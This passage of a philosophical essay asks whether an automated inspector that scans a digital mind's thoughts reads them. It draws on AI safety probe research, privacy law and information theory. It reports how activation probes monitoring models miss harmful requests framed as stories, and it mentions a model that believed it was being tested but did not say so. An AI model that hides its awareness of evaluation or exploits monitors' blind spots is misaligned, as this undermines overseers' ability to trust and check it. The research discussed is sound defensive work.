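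This argument is quite strong when applied to a stored recording with a good search tool. The company's staff could find any thought from the noon hour as easily as Otto finds his address. If Otto knows where the museum is before he checks his notebook, it is hard to say that the staff know nothing of the song until they search for it. If the argument holds, many cases of threatened loss would be actual losses, and Macnish's conclusion about the NSA would be in doubt. One difference is that Otto wrote the notebook himself and accepted each entry as he wrote it, whereas nobody at the company has ever encountered the song.

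The argument is much weaker for an inspector that outputs "no" and deletes everything else. Otto can use the whole notebook to decide what to do, but the company can use only the verdict. Even inside a human head, much of the processing never becomes something the person knows. Someone who scans a list of names for their own may be unable to recall any of the others a moment later. If the inspector is part of the company's extended mind, it may work the same way, in which case the company would have looked through the mind's thoughts and still not know the song.

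That result gives some reason to doubt the premise about reading. People say they read down a list even if they remember none of the names, but they at least take in each name for an instant. It is uncertain whether anyone does that during the noon scan.

### Losing privacy and having a right to it

A person can lose privacy without anyone violating a right. Macnish imagines a couple talking at home with the windows open while a passer-by can't help overhearing. They have lost some privacy, but the passer-by has done nothing wrong. A spy who listens through closed windows with a laser microphone violates their privacy. If they play music against the glass and the spy hears nothing, Macnish says he has tried and failed to violate their informational privacy. On a stricter view, the couple would have a right not to have such a microphone pointed at them at all.

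Register and colleagues write about diminished privacy rather than violations because a violation, as people usually understand the term, requires a right and a moral agent who violates it. A simple inspector could therefore reduce the mind's privacy without violating anything. If the scan did violate a right, the company that ordered it would be responsible.

Hernández (2025) builds on an account by the philosopher Carissa Véliz to argue that intuitions about privacy respond to two separate notions, a descriptive one and a normative right. Someone who separates them could define the loss of privacy by access and the right to privacy by control. The company could then violate the mind's right by recording its thoughts, even if nobody looked and the mind therefore lost no privacy. The German number-plate ruling was similar, since the right at stake was one of control.

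*Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) distinguishes a strict version of such a right, under which certain information about a person is not *accessible* to anyone in any circumstances, from a looser one, under which nobody may access it without that person's permission. A mind that runs on someone else's servers could not have the strict right. It could have the looser one, which would permit the noon scan if the mind had really agreed to it, but it is not clear that a mind has really agreed if the company can switch it off for refusing.

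## Understanding: whether the inspector itself is a reader

The argument that nobody read the mind during the noon scan assumes, as its second premise, that the inspector is not a someone. This premise is harder to defend for inspectors that have to represent a great deal about what a thought means than for those that can reach a verdict without representing any of it.

### From fingerprints to minds

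The simplest inspector is a hash matcher, like the systems that find known abuse images. It represents only a file's fingerprint, not what the file shows, so few people would say it reads the file. It would also be nearly useless for the noon scan, because a newly formed plan would not be on its list of known fingerprints.

A keyword filter detects words by their spelling. It can search text that nobody has seen before, but it responds to "robbery" in the same way whether the writer is planning a robbery, remembering one or plotting a novel. It no more reads the text than a word processor's search function does. In *AI and Spying*, Schneier describes censorship based on particular words as coarse and easy to bypass.

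The filter's main weakness is that it can't distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who quotes the claim that a vaccine is dangerous in order to criticise it is mentioning those words without using them to make the claim. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that the language models of the time also confused the two, and so censored people arguing against misinformation and hate speech. The models made fewer such errors when their instructions explained the distinction.

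Some newer systems look for concepts instead of words. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that detects "cognitive elements" such as "create content" and "personal information" in a language model's internal activity. Logical rules combine these elements to identify threats such as phishing. The method works in any language, but it still resembles a keyword filter, because a mind writing a warning about phishing might activate the same concepts as one writing a phishing email.

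### Probes

Probes represent less than a list of concepts but can be more discerning. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. The simplest probe has one weight for every number in such a list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and averages the totals over all the tokens. If *x*ⱼ is the list for token *j*, *w* is the list of weights and *n* is the number of tokens, then

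score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

The probe outputs "yes" if the score is above a threshold. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on examples that someone has labelled harmful or harmless.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini. A probe that simply averaged its scores across the text missed 99% of the attack requests that the researchers had placed in very long documents, because the harmless text diluted the score. The researchers preferred a design that calculates weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest. An inspector in the noon scan would need something similar, or it could miss a mind that spent one minute of the hour planning a crime.

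The researchers compared their preferred probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they had instructed to classify the same requests.

| Type of request | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | Wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless conversations that resemble the build-up to an attack | Wrongly flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
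| Short requests for attacks | Missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Requests for attacks in very long documents | Missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Requests for attacks written as stories | Missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe did about as well as the language model overall, with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It needs so little because the model it monitors has already computed the activations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic uses. In the first stage, a probe monitors the activations of the AI model Claude during every conversation for signs of help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model examines the conversation and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, and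 the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged. The designers had deliberately made the probe oversensitive, but they also found that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than their language-model classifiers did.

Academic results are similar. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports probes less than 0.2% the size of the model they monitor. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, were 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. The classifier in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average. It almost never flagged mathematics problems or programming tasks, which are easy to tell from harmful requests, but it wrongly flagged between 3% and 6% of one set of general instructions.

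All these probes look for harmful content in a conversation, which is easier than detecting whether the model itself intends to do something. Even if somebody built a probe for criminal plans, it would reduce the whole hour to one score. That score would depend on what the mind was thinking about, but it would reveal much less than the thoughts themselves.

### Language models and digital minds as inspectors

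A language model that judges a transcript has to represent much more. The company gives it the text and a question, such as whether the writer intends to commit a crime. To answer reliably, it must keep track of who does what and whether the writer means it. It can usually also summarise the text, explain its verdict and answer other questions about the same passage. We would say a person who could do all this with a letter had read it.

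Software might be able to write a transcript of a digital mind's thoughts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in English, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more the description must have captured. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. An inspector that wrote such descriptions for the whole hour and then judged them would come close to the thought logging that Chalmers imagines.

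The most capable inspector is the one Bostrom and Shulman propose, a digital mind with full access to the hardware. They hold that a computer running the right processes could be conscious, so on their assumptions this inspector could follow the song and the quarrel much as a human reader would. The second premise is then false, even if the inspector later forgets everything. A company that used such an inspector could still say that no *human* had read the mind, but that is a weaker claim than the argument was meant to prove.

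### The dilemma

These differences create a dilemma for anyone who wants a reliable inspector that reads nothing. An inspector too simple to understand thoughts may be unable to tell a robbery from a novel about one, but an inspector that can tell them apart seems to have understood the thoughts.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, provide evidence that a simple inspector can look more discerning than it is. Their probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 98% accuracy on test examples from the same datasets they were trained on. The researchers then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between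 83% and 100%. The probes had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

But little in these probes' training required them to learn anything subtler. Their training data contrasted harmful requests with ordinary instructions and questions, and a classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on familiar data. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and their preferred probe wrongly flagged fewer than half as many new questions of this kind as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A simple inspector can therefore make some fine distinctions if its training requires them.

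The requests written as stories are closest to the case of the novel, although the error is reversed because a real request looks like fiction. The preferred probe missed twice as many of these requests as the language model. This may suggest that understanding helps, but another version of the probe missed only 23%, so the result doesn't show that probes in general can't make such distinctions.

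The other half of the dilemma assumes that an inspector must understand a distinction to draw it reliably. The philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to doubt this in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A table that paired every possible hour of thought with the correct verdict would likewise always be right without understanding anything. Nobody could build such a table, but a probe achieves something similar by relying on work the monitored system has already done. *Safety Beyond the Interface* says that safety-relevant information "already lives in LLM hidden states".

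A mailroom clerk who can't read French can still sort French letters correctly if the senders put the urgent ones in red envelopes. The digital mind may likewise mark its thoughts in a way the probe can detect. If it is plotting a novel about a robbery, it has to keep track that the robbery is fictional, or it might start preparing for a real one. Something in its processing must therefore differ between fiction and intention, and a probe that responded to that difference could be accurate without understanding either.

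This is a good answer to the dilemma, and the second premise still holds for probes. But somebody has to understand the examples used to train the probe. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of Google's, and a language model labelled Anthropic's. To train a probe for criminal plans, the company would need examples of minds with and without such plans, and would probably have to read some minds to get them. The company might therefore be able to scan the digital mind at noon without reading it only because it had already read others.

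Developers also bring in a more capable inspector when a probe is unsure. Kramár and colleagues got fewer errors by referring about 8% of requests to a language model than by using either system alone. Minds whose innocent thoughts resemble guilty ones are the most likely to need this second look. The composer of the song might therefore be scanned only by a probe, while the crime novelist would be examined by something much more like a reader.

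### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a program can answer questions about a text without understanding it, and his argument would apply to a language model too. He was responding to claims about a program that answered questions about simple stories. If a story says that a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program can answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so. An inspector draws the same sort of inference when it detects a criminal plan in thoughts that never state one.

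Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside receive answers as good as a native speaker's, but Searle understands none of the questions, the answers or the stories they are about. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand them either.

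The inspector could work in the same way. Suppose the company replaces its computer with a clerk who carries out the inspector's program by hand. She has every number from the hour on her desk, follows the rules and writes down "no". She is a someone, so the second premise is false in this case, but she learns nothing about the song or the quarrel and has not read the mind. The argument instead needs the premise that the inspector does not come to understand the mind's thoughts.

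Searle would accept that premise for any inspector that is only a program. He says people describe a thermostat as perceiving changes in temperature because "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality", meaning we describe our tools in terms of our own purposes. If he is right, Boyden's comparison of email scanning to a thermostat would apply to the most sophisticated language model as well as to a word check.

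The best-known objection, the systems reply, concedes that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system of man, rules and notes does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out a related objection, the virtual mind reply, which avoids this answer. It holds that running the program may create a new mind distinct from both the man and the system. If the room answered questions about its height, its breakfast and its opinion of Mao, the answers would not express Searle's memories or beliefs. Whoever understood the questions would not be Searle, so his failure to understand them proves little. Similarly, the clerk's ignorance of the song doesn't show that nothing in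 the inspector understood it.

Most of these objections draw on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, not by what it is made of. On this view, an inspector understands a plan if its internal states play the role of understanding, such as supporting inferences and answers to new questions. A probe's single score can't do this, but a language model's states do much more of it, although some functionalists would add that words have meaning only for a system that can perceive and act in the world.

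Searle's argument is hard to use in defense of the noon scan, because the digital mind is a running program too. If running a program can never produce understanding, the mind had no thoughts about a song or a quarrel to read, and there was no reason to inspect it for a plan. A defender who accepts that the mind has thoughts can't dismiss the inspector just for being a program. She could say that the mind runs on special hardware with the causal powers of a brain, which Searle thought a machine might have, while the inspector runs on an ordinary computer. Otherwise she has to show that the inspector's program is the wrong kind to produce understanding. That is easy for a hash matcher and plausible for a probe, but much harder for an inspector that could discuss the mind's thoughts in detail.

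### If sentience is the test

Posner's reason for denying that computers invade privacy was that they aren't sentient, not that they lack understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for philosophers who don't follow Searle in linking the two, a program might create understanding without consciousness. A robot might also have the consciousness of a dog without understanding language.

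If reading requires sentience, a language model that followed every thought in the hour but felt nothing has not read the mind. But sentience can't be enough, because the clerk is sentient and has read nothing. On this view, the inspector would have to be conscious of the mind's thoughts as it understood them, not just conscious of something else while it worked.

Much of the discomfort of exposure comes from the idea that somebody is aware of us, and an inspector that feels nothing can't be amused by the song or disgusted by the quarrel. But if two inspectors compiled the same detailed log and issued the same verdict, and only one was sentient, it would be strange to say that only the sentient one had found out what the mind was thinking. Sentience seems to matter more to how bad it is to be read than to whether one has been read.

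The test would also be very hard to apply. Bostrom and Shulman write that it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to some degree. They say that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be conscious, but that those theories may be wrong. They think that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation, so a company could be fairly confident that a keyword filter isn't sentient. It could be less confident about the kind of inspector it would most like to use, one that can tell plans from fiction.

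### Violating privacy merely by thinking

If an inspector can understand, its thinking might wrong the mind it inspects even if it discloses nothing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI that models somebody's inner thoughts might violate privacy "merely by thinking". Their point is that a greater ability to analyze information that is already available can threaten privacy, just as new ways of collecting information can. Their other example is an AI that uses ordinary photographs of a clothed person to show what that person looks like naked.

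The photographs are a less pure case because the AI displays the result where other people can see it, whereas the model of someone's thoughts doesn't have to leave the AI. If building that model violates privacy, the violation must lie in what the AI works out, since it started with only public information.

An obvious objection is that people do this all the time. A perceptive colleague may guess from a man's face that his marriage is in trouble, and few would say she has violated his privacy. Bostrom and Shulman could reply that their AI's model is detailed and accurate, whereas the colleague has only a hunch. That reply makes their suggestion more plausible, but it also makes the violation a matter of degree, and they don't say how good a guess has to be to count as one.

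The suggestion is easier to apply to the noon scan, where the inspector works from the mind's private processing and doesn't need to guess. It gives the company a reason to prefer an inspector that works out as little as possible. To answer its question, an inspector may have to establish that the robbery is fictional, but it doesn't have to work out why the friend was angry. If it works that out anyway, it has intruded further on the mind, even though the verdict is still "no". This holds only if the inspector really thinks. If the inspector is a probe or a keyword filter, nobody is thinking about the mind, and any violation has to come from what the company does with the result.

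### Spying without listeners

Defining reading as something only people do used to have a practical advantage, because a shortage of human readers limited how much anyone could read. Schneier argues that AI is about to remove this limit. He distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective doing surveillance reports where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one who is spying plants a bug and reports what the person said.

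The internet made surveillance cheap because phones, credit cards and websites record people's movements and purchases automatically. Spying remained expensive because someone still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Language models can now summarise an hour-long meeting on a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. They make mistakes, as human listeners do, but companies can copy the software as often as they like. It can also process old recordings, so an agency doesn't have to decide in advance whom to spy on.

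Schneier suggests that poor data from keywords was "almost certainly" the reason Google stopped using the contents of Gmail for advertising. Google gave a different explanation, and he offers little evidence for his own. But if he is right, people's emails were partly protected because the software understood them badly, and better software will remove that protection.

Many of his examples end with a person learning what someone said, so they involve human reading on any definition. But in one, he imagines asking an AI to find everyone who is plotting a crime, which is the noon scan applied to a whole population. The AI could report only the plotters' names after following the private conversations of millions of people it never mentioned. On the view that only people read, nobody would have read those conversations. Yet an agency that wanted the same list in 1980 would have had to employ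 people to listen to every conversation, and nobody would have doubted that they were spying.

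## Verdict: how much a yes or no reveals

Even if the inspector read the mind during the noon scan, perhaps no human did. That depends on the argument's third premise, that the people who receive the verdict do not learn the mind's thoughts. If the inspector has no other way to send them a message, they receive only "yes" or "no". Information theory, the mathematics of communication, sets a limit on how much one such word can reveal.

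### Measuring a verdict in bits

The theory measures uncertainty in bits. Before you look at a tossed coin, you have one bit of uncertainty about it. If the coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000, you have much less, because you can guess heads and nearly always be right. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome. If *V* is the verdict and *p* is the probability of a "yes", the entropy of the verdict is

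H(*V*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The average information in a yes-or-no verdict is highest, at one bit, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and zero when everyone knows the verdict in advance.

*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) sets out how computer scientists apply this idea to a program with a secret input and a visible output. They measure the leakage by the mutual information between the two, which is the uncertainty about the secret before anyone sees the output, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For the noon scan, the secret is the hour of thought, *T*. Mutual information comes out the same in either direction, so we can also calculate it from the verdict:

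leakage = H(*V*) − H(*V* | *T*)

The last term is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain for someone who knew every thought in the hour. It is zero if the inspector always gives the same verdict on the same thoughts, and positive if chance plays a part. It can't be negative, so the leakage can't exceed H(*V*). One verdict therefore can't reveal more than one bit on average, however much the inspector understood while reaching it.

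Suppose one mind in a million is planning a crime and the inspector makes no mistakes. The probability of a "yes" is then 0.000001, and the formula gives a leakage of about 0.00002 bits. By this measure, the company would have to scan about 47,000 minds to learn as much as it would from one coin toss.

### What the average hides

That figure is an average of two very different amounts. A "no" reveals only about 0.0000014 bits, because it was almost certain in advance. A "yes" reveals log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. The formula weights each verdict by its probability, so a "yes" adds only about 0.00002 bits to the average, even though it reveals about 20 bits about the mind that receives it.

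Average leakage would also be a strange guide to policy. Suppose the company scans only people against whom it has strong evidence, so that each is as likely as not to have a plan. Each verdict then carries a full bit of information, about 47,000 times as much as when the company scans everyone. Anyone who judged privacy by the average leakage per mind would have to prefer scanning everybody without evidence to scanning one suspect on good evidence.

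*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) says the essential problem with mutual information is that it relies on an average. It describes the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, which measures how much the output improves an observer's chance of guessing the secret.

Suppose the hour could have gone in a million equally likely ways, only one of which included a criminal plan. Before the verdict, someone guessing the whole hour has one chance in a million of being right. If the verdict is "yes", they are certain to guess correctly, and if it is "no", they have one chance in 999,999. Averaged over both verdicts, their chance is two in a million. The verdict has doubled their chance, which counts as leaking one bit rather than 0.00002.

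However, the company may care only about the quarrel rather than the whole hour, or be content with a rough idea of the song. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes gain functions, which researchers use to handle such cases. A gain function assigns a score to every guess for every possible secret, so it can reward a guess that gets only part of the secret right, or allow the observer several tries.

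*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* reports the "miracle" theorem, which shows that no choice of scores can raise the leakage above the highest min-entropy leakage the system allows. For an output with two possible values, that maximum is one bit. So whatever the company wants to find out about the mind, one verdict can at most double its expected score.

This is the best mathematical support for the third premise. It means a single "yes" or "no" can't, on average, take a recipient from knowing almost nothing about a mind to knowing a great deal. But a recipient who starts with an even chance of being right needs that chance to double only once to be certain.

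### What bits don't measure

The number of bits in a verdict measures how much it tells the recipients that they didn't already know, not how private that information is. Suppose the company asks whether the mind believes in God, and has no idea what the answer will be. The verdict carries one bit, as does the answer to whether the mind's song has an odd or even number of lines, if that is equally uncertain. A "yes" to the question about the crime carries 20 bits, but so would a "yes" to whether the mind is thinking about a particular obscure football match, if one mind in a million is.

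*An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) gives two ways to compare an observer's expected gain before and after seeing an output: dividing the later gain by the earlier one, or subtracting the earlier from the later. When the company tries to guess the whole hour, the verdict about the crime doubles its chance of success, but only from one in a million to two in a million. When it tries to guess whether the mind believes in God, the verdict also doubles its chance, but from 50% to 100%. Subtracting captures this difference, so it is closer to what most people would care about, but it still doesn't distinguish learning someone's religion from learning the number of lines in a song.

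Gain functions could capture that distinction if someone scored guesses about religion higher than guesses about lines, but the distinction would then come from the person who set the scores, not from the mathematics. The scores also measure what the observer gains, which may differ from what the mind loses. A company that doesn't care about religion gains nothing by learning that the mind believes in God, even though the mind may have kept that belief secret.

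The question about God is a clear counterexample to the third premise. If the verdict is "yes" and the recipients trust it, they know one of the mind's beliefs as fully as if the mind had told them. A "no" is almost as revealing, whereas a "no" about the crime adds almost nothing to what they already assumed. Limiting the inspector to one word therefore doesn't ensure that the recipients remain ignorant of the mind's thoughts.

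### Asking again

A series of *k* verdicts can come out in 2ᵏ different ways, so 20 verdicts can distinguish up to 1,048,576 possibilities. Suppose the company wants to know which of a million people the mind quarrelled with. It lists their names and asks whether that person is in the first half. Each verdict lets it discard half of the remaining names, so it finds the right one within 20 questions, even though no verdict reveals more than one bit and nobody at the company sees the quarrel.

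The company could even use the inspector to copy out the song. Computers typically store each character of English text as eight binary digits, so the words of a song 1,000 characters long take up 8,000 digits. The company could ask whether the first digit is a 1, then the second, and so on. At a thousand scans a second, it would have all the words in eight seconds. An employee who then looked at them would have read the song by any ordinary standard, though no single verdict would count as reading. The third premise can therefore be true of each verdict without being true of all 8,000 together.

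Asking the same question repeatedly also reveals timing. If the inspector reports once a second whether the mind is thinking about its friend, after an hour the company has 3,600 verdicts showing when the friend came to mind and for how long. Repetition can also improve accuracy if the inspector's mistakes are random, but not if it makes the same mistake whenever it scans the same thought.

Verdicts can also expose minds that nobody scanned. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* uses the term Dalenius leakage for what an output can reveal about a secret related to the one the system examined. A verdict about one person's beliefs may reveal a little about their family's. But a digital mind could have a thousand exact copies, made a minute before the scan. If the company scans one copy to find out whether it believes in God, the company also learns what nearly all the others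 believe.

Limiting each scan to one word is therefore weak protection if the company chooses the questions, because it can ask about God in one scan and the quarrel in the next. If a court fixes one question and the number of times the inspector may answer it, the answers can reveal at most one bit each, and the court can judge in advance how private they would be. The German judges set a similar limit on the police when they required the list of number plates to suit the purpose of each check.

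Whether the question is public also matters. A mind that knows only that it received a "no" can't tell whether the company was asking about murder or religion, and nobody outside the company can object to a question they have never seen. Publishing the question might help a guilty mind disguise its plans, which is a reason to keep some technical details secret but only a weak reason to hide the subject.

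### A billion minds

So far we have assumed that the inspector makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it detects 99% of people who are planning crimes and wrongly flags 0.1% of those who aren't. It scans a billion people, of whom 1,000 are planning crimes.

| Verdict | Offenders | Innocent minds |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 990 | 999,999 |
| "No" | 10 | 998,999,001 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |

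The inspector flags about a million minds, and only about one in 1,000 of them is an offender. Innocent minds outnumber offenders by almost a million to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false positives than there are offenders. The assumed rate is not pessimistic, since the probe that Kramár and colleagues preferred wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. That rate would produce about seven million false positives here.

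These mistakes seem to help the third premise. A "yes" from a perfect inspector makes the recipients certain of a criminal plan, but a "yes" from this one only raises the probability from one in a million to about one in 1,000. They gain about 10 bits of evidence instead of 20, and the flagged mind is still almost certainly innocent. The company could truthfully say it doesn't know what any flagged mind is planning, but then it has very little reason to shut one down.

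A false positive can also reveal something about an innocent mind. If the inspector always gives the same verdict on the same thoughts, its mistakes must depend on the thoughts themselves. The verdict then leaks about 0.011 bits on average, more than 500 times as much as a perfect inspector's, but only about 0.00001 bits of that concern crime. The rest is about which innocent thoughts cause false positives. If the company knows that its inspector confuses crime novels with crimes, it can infer from a "yes" that the mind may well be writing a novel.

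The company will presumably want to find the 990 offenders among the million flagged minds. If employees spend an hour reviewing each recording, the work will take about 500 of them a year of full-time work, and they will read the thoughts of almost a million innocent people. The scan then leads to a review that reveals far more than the verdict did, however courts rule on officers who open a file after a hash match.

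A second inspector could reduce the number of reviews. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, the two together would flag about 980 offenders and 1,000 innocent minds. But independence would be hard to achieve, because a novel realistic enough to fool one inspector may well fool the other.

### Testing what people recognise

Researchers and police have already tried something like a verdict-only scan on people. A concealed information test shows a suspect details of a crime, such as the type of weapon, mixed with plausible alternatives. If the suspect's body or brain responds more strongly to the true details, the examiner concludes that the suspect recognises them. The test is meant to show whether someone has knowledge that only the culprit and the investigators should have. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner (2025) explain in *Decoding deception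 with the P300* that it doesn't detect lies in general.

One version relies on the P300, a change in the brain's electrical activity that scalp electrodes can detect roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something that stands out to them. Farwell and Donchin (1991), in *The Truth Will Out*, had 20 people each take part in one of two mock espionage scenarios, then tested everyone on both. Short phrases appeared on a screen for 300 milliseconds each. About a sixth were targets, which participants had to pick out by pressing a switch. Their brain responses to the targets showed the researchers what each person's P300 looked like. Another sixth were probes, which came from the scenario. The rest were irrelevant, and the probes also looked irrelevant to anyone who had not taken part in that scenario.

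The method reached no decision in 12.5% of cases, and all its decisions were correct. A second experiment, on four people's knowledge of their own minor offences, also produced no errors. These results are impressive but come from very few people. In the first experiment, 17 of the 20 tests on a scenario the person knew nothing about produced a verdict. All 17 verdicts were correct, but that is compatible with an underlying false-positive rate as high as about 16%.

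Farwell later promoted a version of the test called brain fingerprinting and claimed 100% accuracy in all his studies. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar, Donchin and colleagues (2012), in *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, replied that the peer-reviewed evidence covered only 30 participants, with 48 correct and six indeterminate decisions. They added that a P300 follows any event that violates a person's expectations, so it is not simply a sign of memory. Later that year, Farwell, Richardson and Richardson (2012), in *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses*, reported no errors in 76 tests. Some of these concerned crimes with real legal consequences, or came with a $100,000 reward for beating the test.

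A team in New Zealand then tested Farwell's system independently, following his rules. In *Classification accuracy of the event-related potentials-based Brain Fingerprinting*, Afzali, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested people on real incidents from their own lives or someone else's, such as a trip to Canada. The system correctly classified 15 of the 16 people who knew about the incident and returned no verdict on the other. Of the 15 who didn't know about it, the system correctly classified 14 and wrongly classified one as knowing.

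The paper gives a false-positive rate of 3.2%, which is one error among all 31 people. But only the 15 who lacked the information could produce a false positive, so the relevant rate is one in 15, or 6.7%. Including the team's two earlier studies, which also had one false positive each, the system wrongly flagged three of the 44 uninformed people who completed the test. At that rate, scanning a billion uninformed people would wrongly flag almost 70 million.

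Afzali and colleagues also retested the 16 informed people after telling half to suppress the memory and the other half to think about a different event. The system classified all 16 as informed, so refusing to think about something may not be enough to conceal it. But Knappe and colleagues found that attempts to beat P300 tests weaken them overall, though one newer protocol is more resistant.

In their analysis of 54 studies or experimental conditions, informed and uninformed responses differed by a large average of 1.59 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen informed person should respond more strongly than a randomly chosen uninformed person about 87% of the time. In a new study, that figure could plausibly fall anywhere from 59%, not much better than a coin toss, to 98%. This suggests that the tests' accuracy depends heavily on how researchers run them. The analysis left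 out studies that used Farwell's statistical method, so it doesn't directly test his claims.

Like the recipients of the inspector's verdict, the examiner learns very little. The investigators wrote the probes, so they already know what the weapon was, and they learn from the test only whether the suspect knows too. They don't learn how the suspect found out. A witness would recognise the weapon, and so might someone who had read about the crime in a newspaper.

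But investigators could also use a recognition test to discover something new. If they don't know where a suspect buried some money, they could divide a map into 16 squares, see which one produces a response, divide that square into 16 and repeat. After five rounds they would have narrowed the location to about a millionth of the map, if the test made no mistakes and the suspect recognised the right square each time.

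### *Selvi* and the privacy of mental processes

In *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India considered whether the police may force such tests on people. The tests were the polygraph, interviews under drugs such as sodium pentothal, and a brain test that the judges described as a P300 test. A lower court had held that the polygraph and the brain test could not compel testimony, because the person doesn't have to say anything. Defenders added that the tests caused no bodily harm and that investigators would use the results only to find other evidence.

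The judges disagreed. Article 20(3) of the Indian constitution protects people accused of crimes from having to give evidence against themselves. The judges reasoned that an examiner who draws inferences from the results "is able to derive knowledge from the subject's mind" that investigators could not otherwise have obtained. They therefore treated the results as personal testimony, even if the person stays silent. Blood and DNA samples are different because the police can analyse them without measuring a response that depends on the person's mental faculties.

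The judges also distinguished physical privacy from the privacy of a person's mental processes. Indian law lets the police arrest and search people, but the judges found no law that permitted forcible interference with someone's mental processes. They ruled that nobody may be forced to undergo any of the three techniques, in a criminal investigation or otherwise.

The ruling is strong evidence against the third premise when the question is well chosen. For the judges, it was enough that the examiner learned one relevant piece of knowledge, rather than a whole train of thought. The protection covers a person's choice between speaking and staying silent, whether the answer would incriminate or clear them. As in the German ruling on number plates, it therefore applies before anyone knows the verdict.

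Someone could accept the judgment and still deny that the examiner reads minds, because a P300 may be more like a knee reflex than a sentence. A doctor who tests that reflex learns about the patient's nervous system without learning any thoughts. The comparison is fair for some recognition tests, but it doesn't fit a verdict that reports a belief or an intention, because the recipients then know what the mind believes or intends.

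The judges also doubted that the tests were reliable, but a perfectly reliable inspector would still face part of their objection. They justified the right against self-incrimination on the grounds that statements should be reliable and voluntary, and greater accuracy helps only with reliability. Their concerns about confining people in laboratories and giving them drugs would be harder to apply to the noon scan, because an inspector can scan a digital mind without doing either.

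The court allowed tests that people agree to. It endorsed official guidelines that require access to a lawyer and consent recorded before a magistrate. Even then, the results are not admissible as evidence, because the person has no conscious control over the responses. Investigators may still use what the results help them discover.

That lack of control makes consent to a series of questions especially doubtful. The Indian judges quoted Justice Beetz of the Supreme Court of Canada, who pointed out in a case about hypnosis that a suspect in an ordinary interrogation can agree or refuse to answer each question. Someone under hypnosis or a truth drug loses that choice, even if they consented at the start. A digital mind that agrees to let the inspector look for a criminal plan is in the same position. If the company then asks about God, or begins dividing a list of names in half, the mind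 can't refuse to answer and may not know that anyone has asked.

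## Forgetting: inspectors that erase or never see what they examine

A one-word verdict limits what people learn from the noon scan, but an inspector that followed the song and the quarrel may still remember them an hour later. The company could then question it, or a thief could steal it. Some writers propose making the inspector forget. Cryptographers and arms-control researchers have worked on inspectors that never hold the information in a readable form.

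### Monitors that return to a saved state

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes using forgetful inspectors to enforce treaties. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of its own emulations. Both want to restrict a dangerous technology, but neither wants the other's inspectors to leave with its military secrets.

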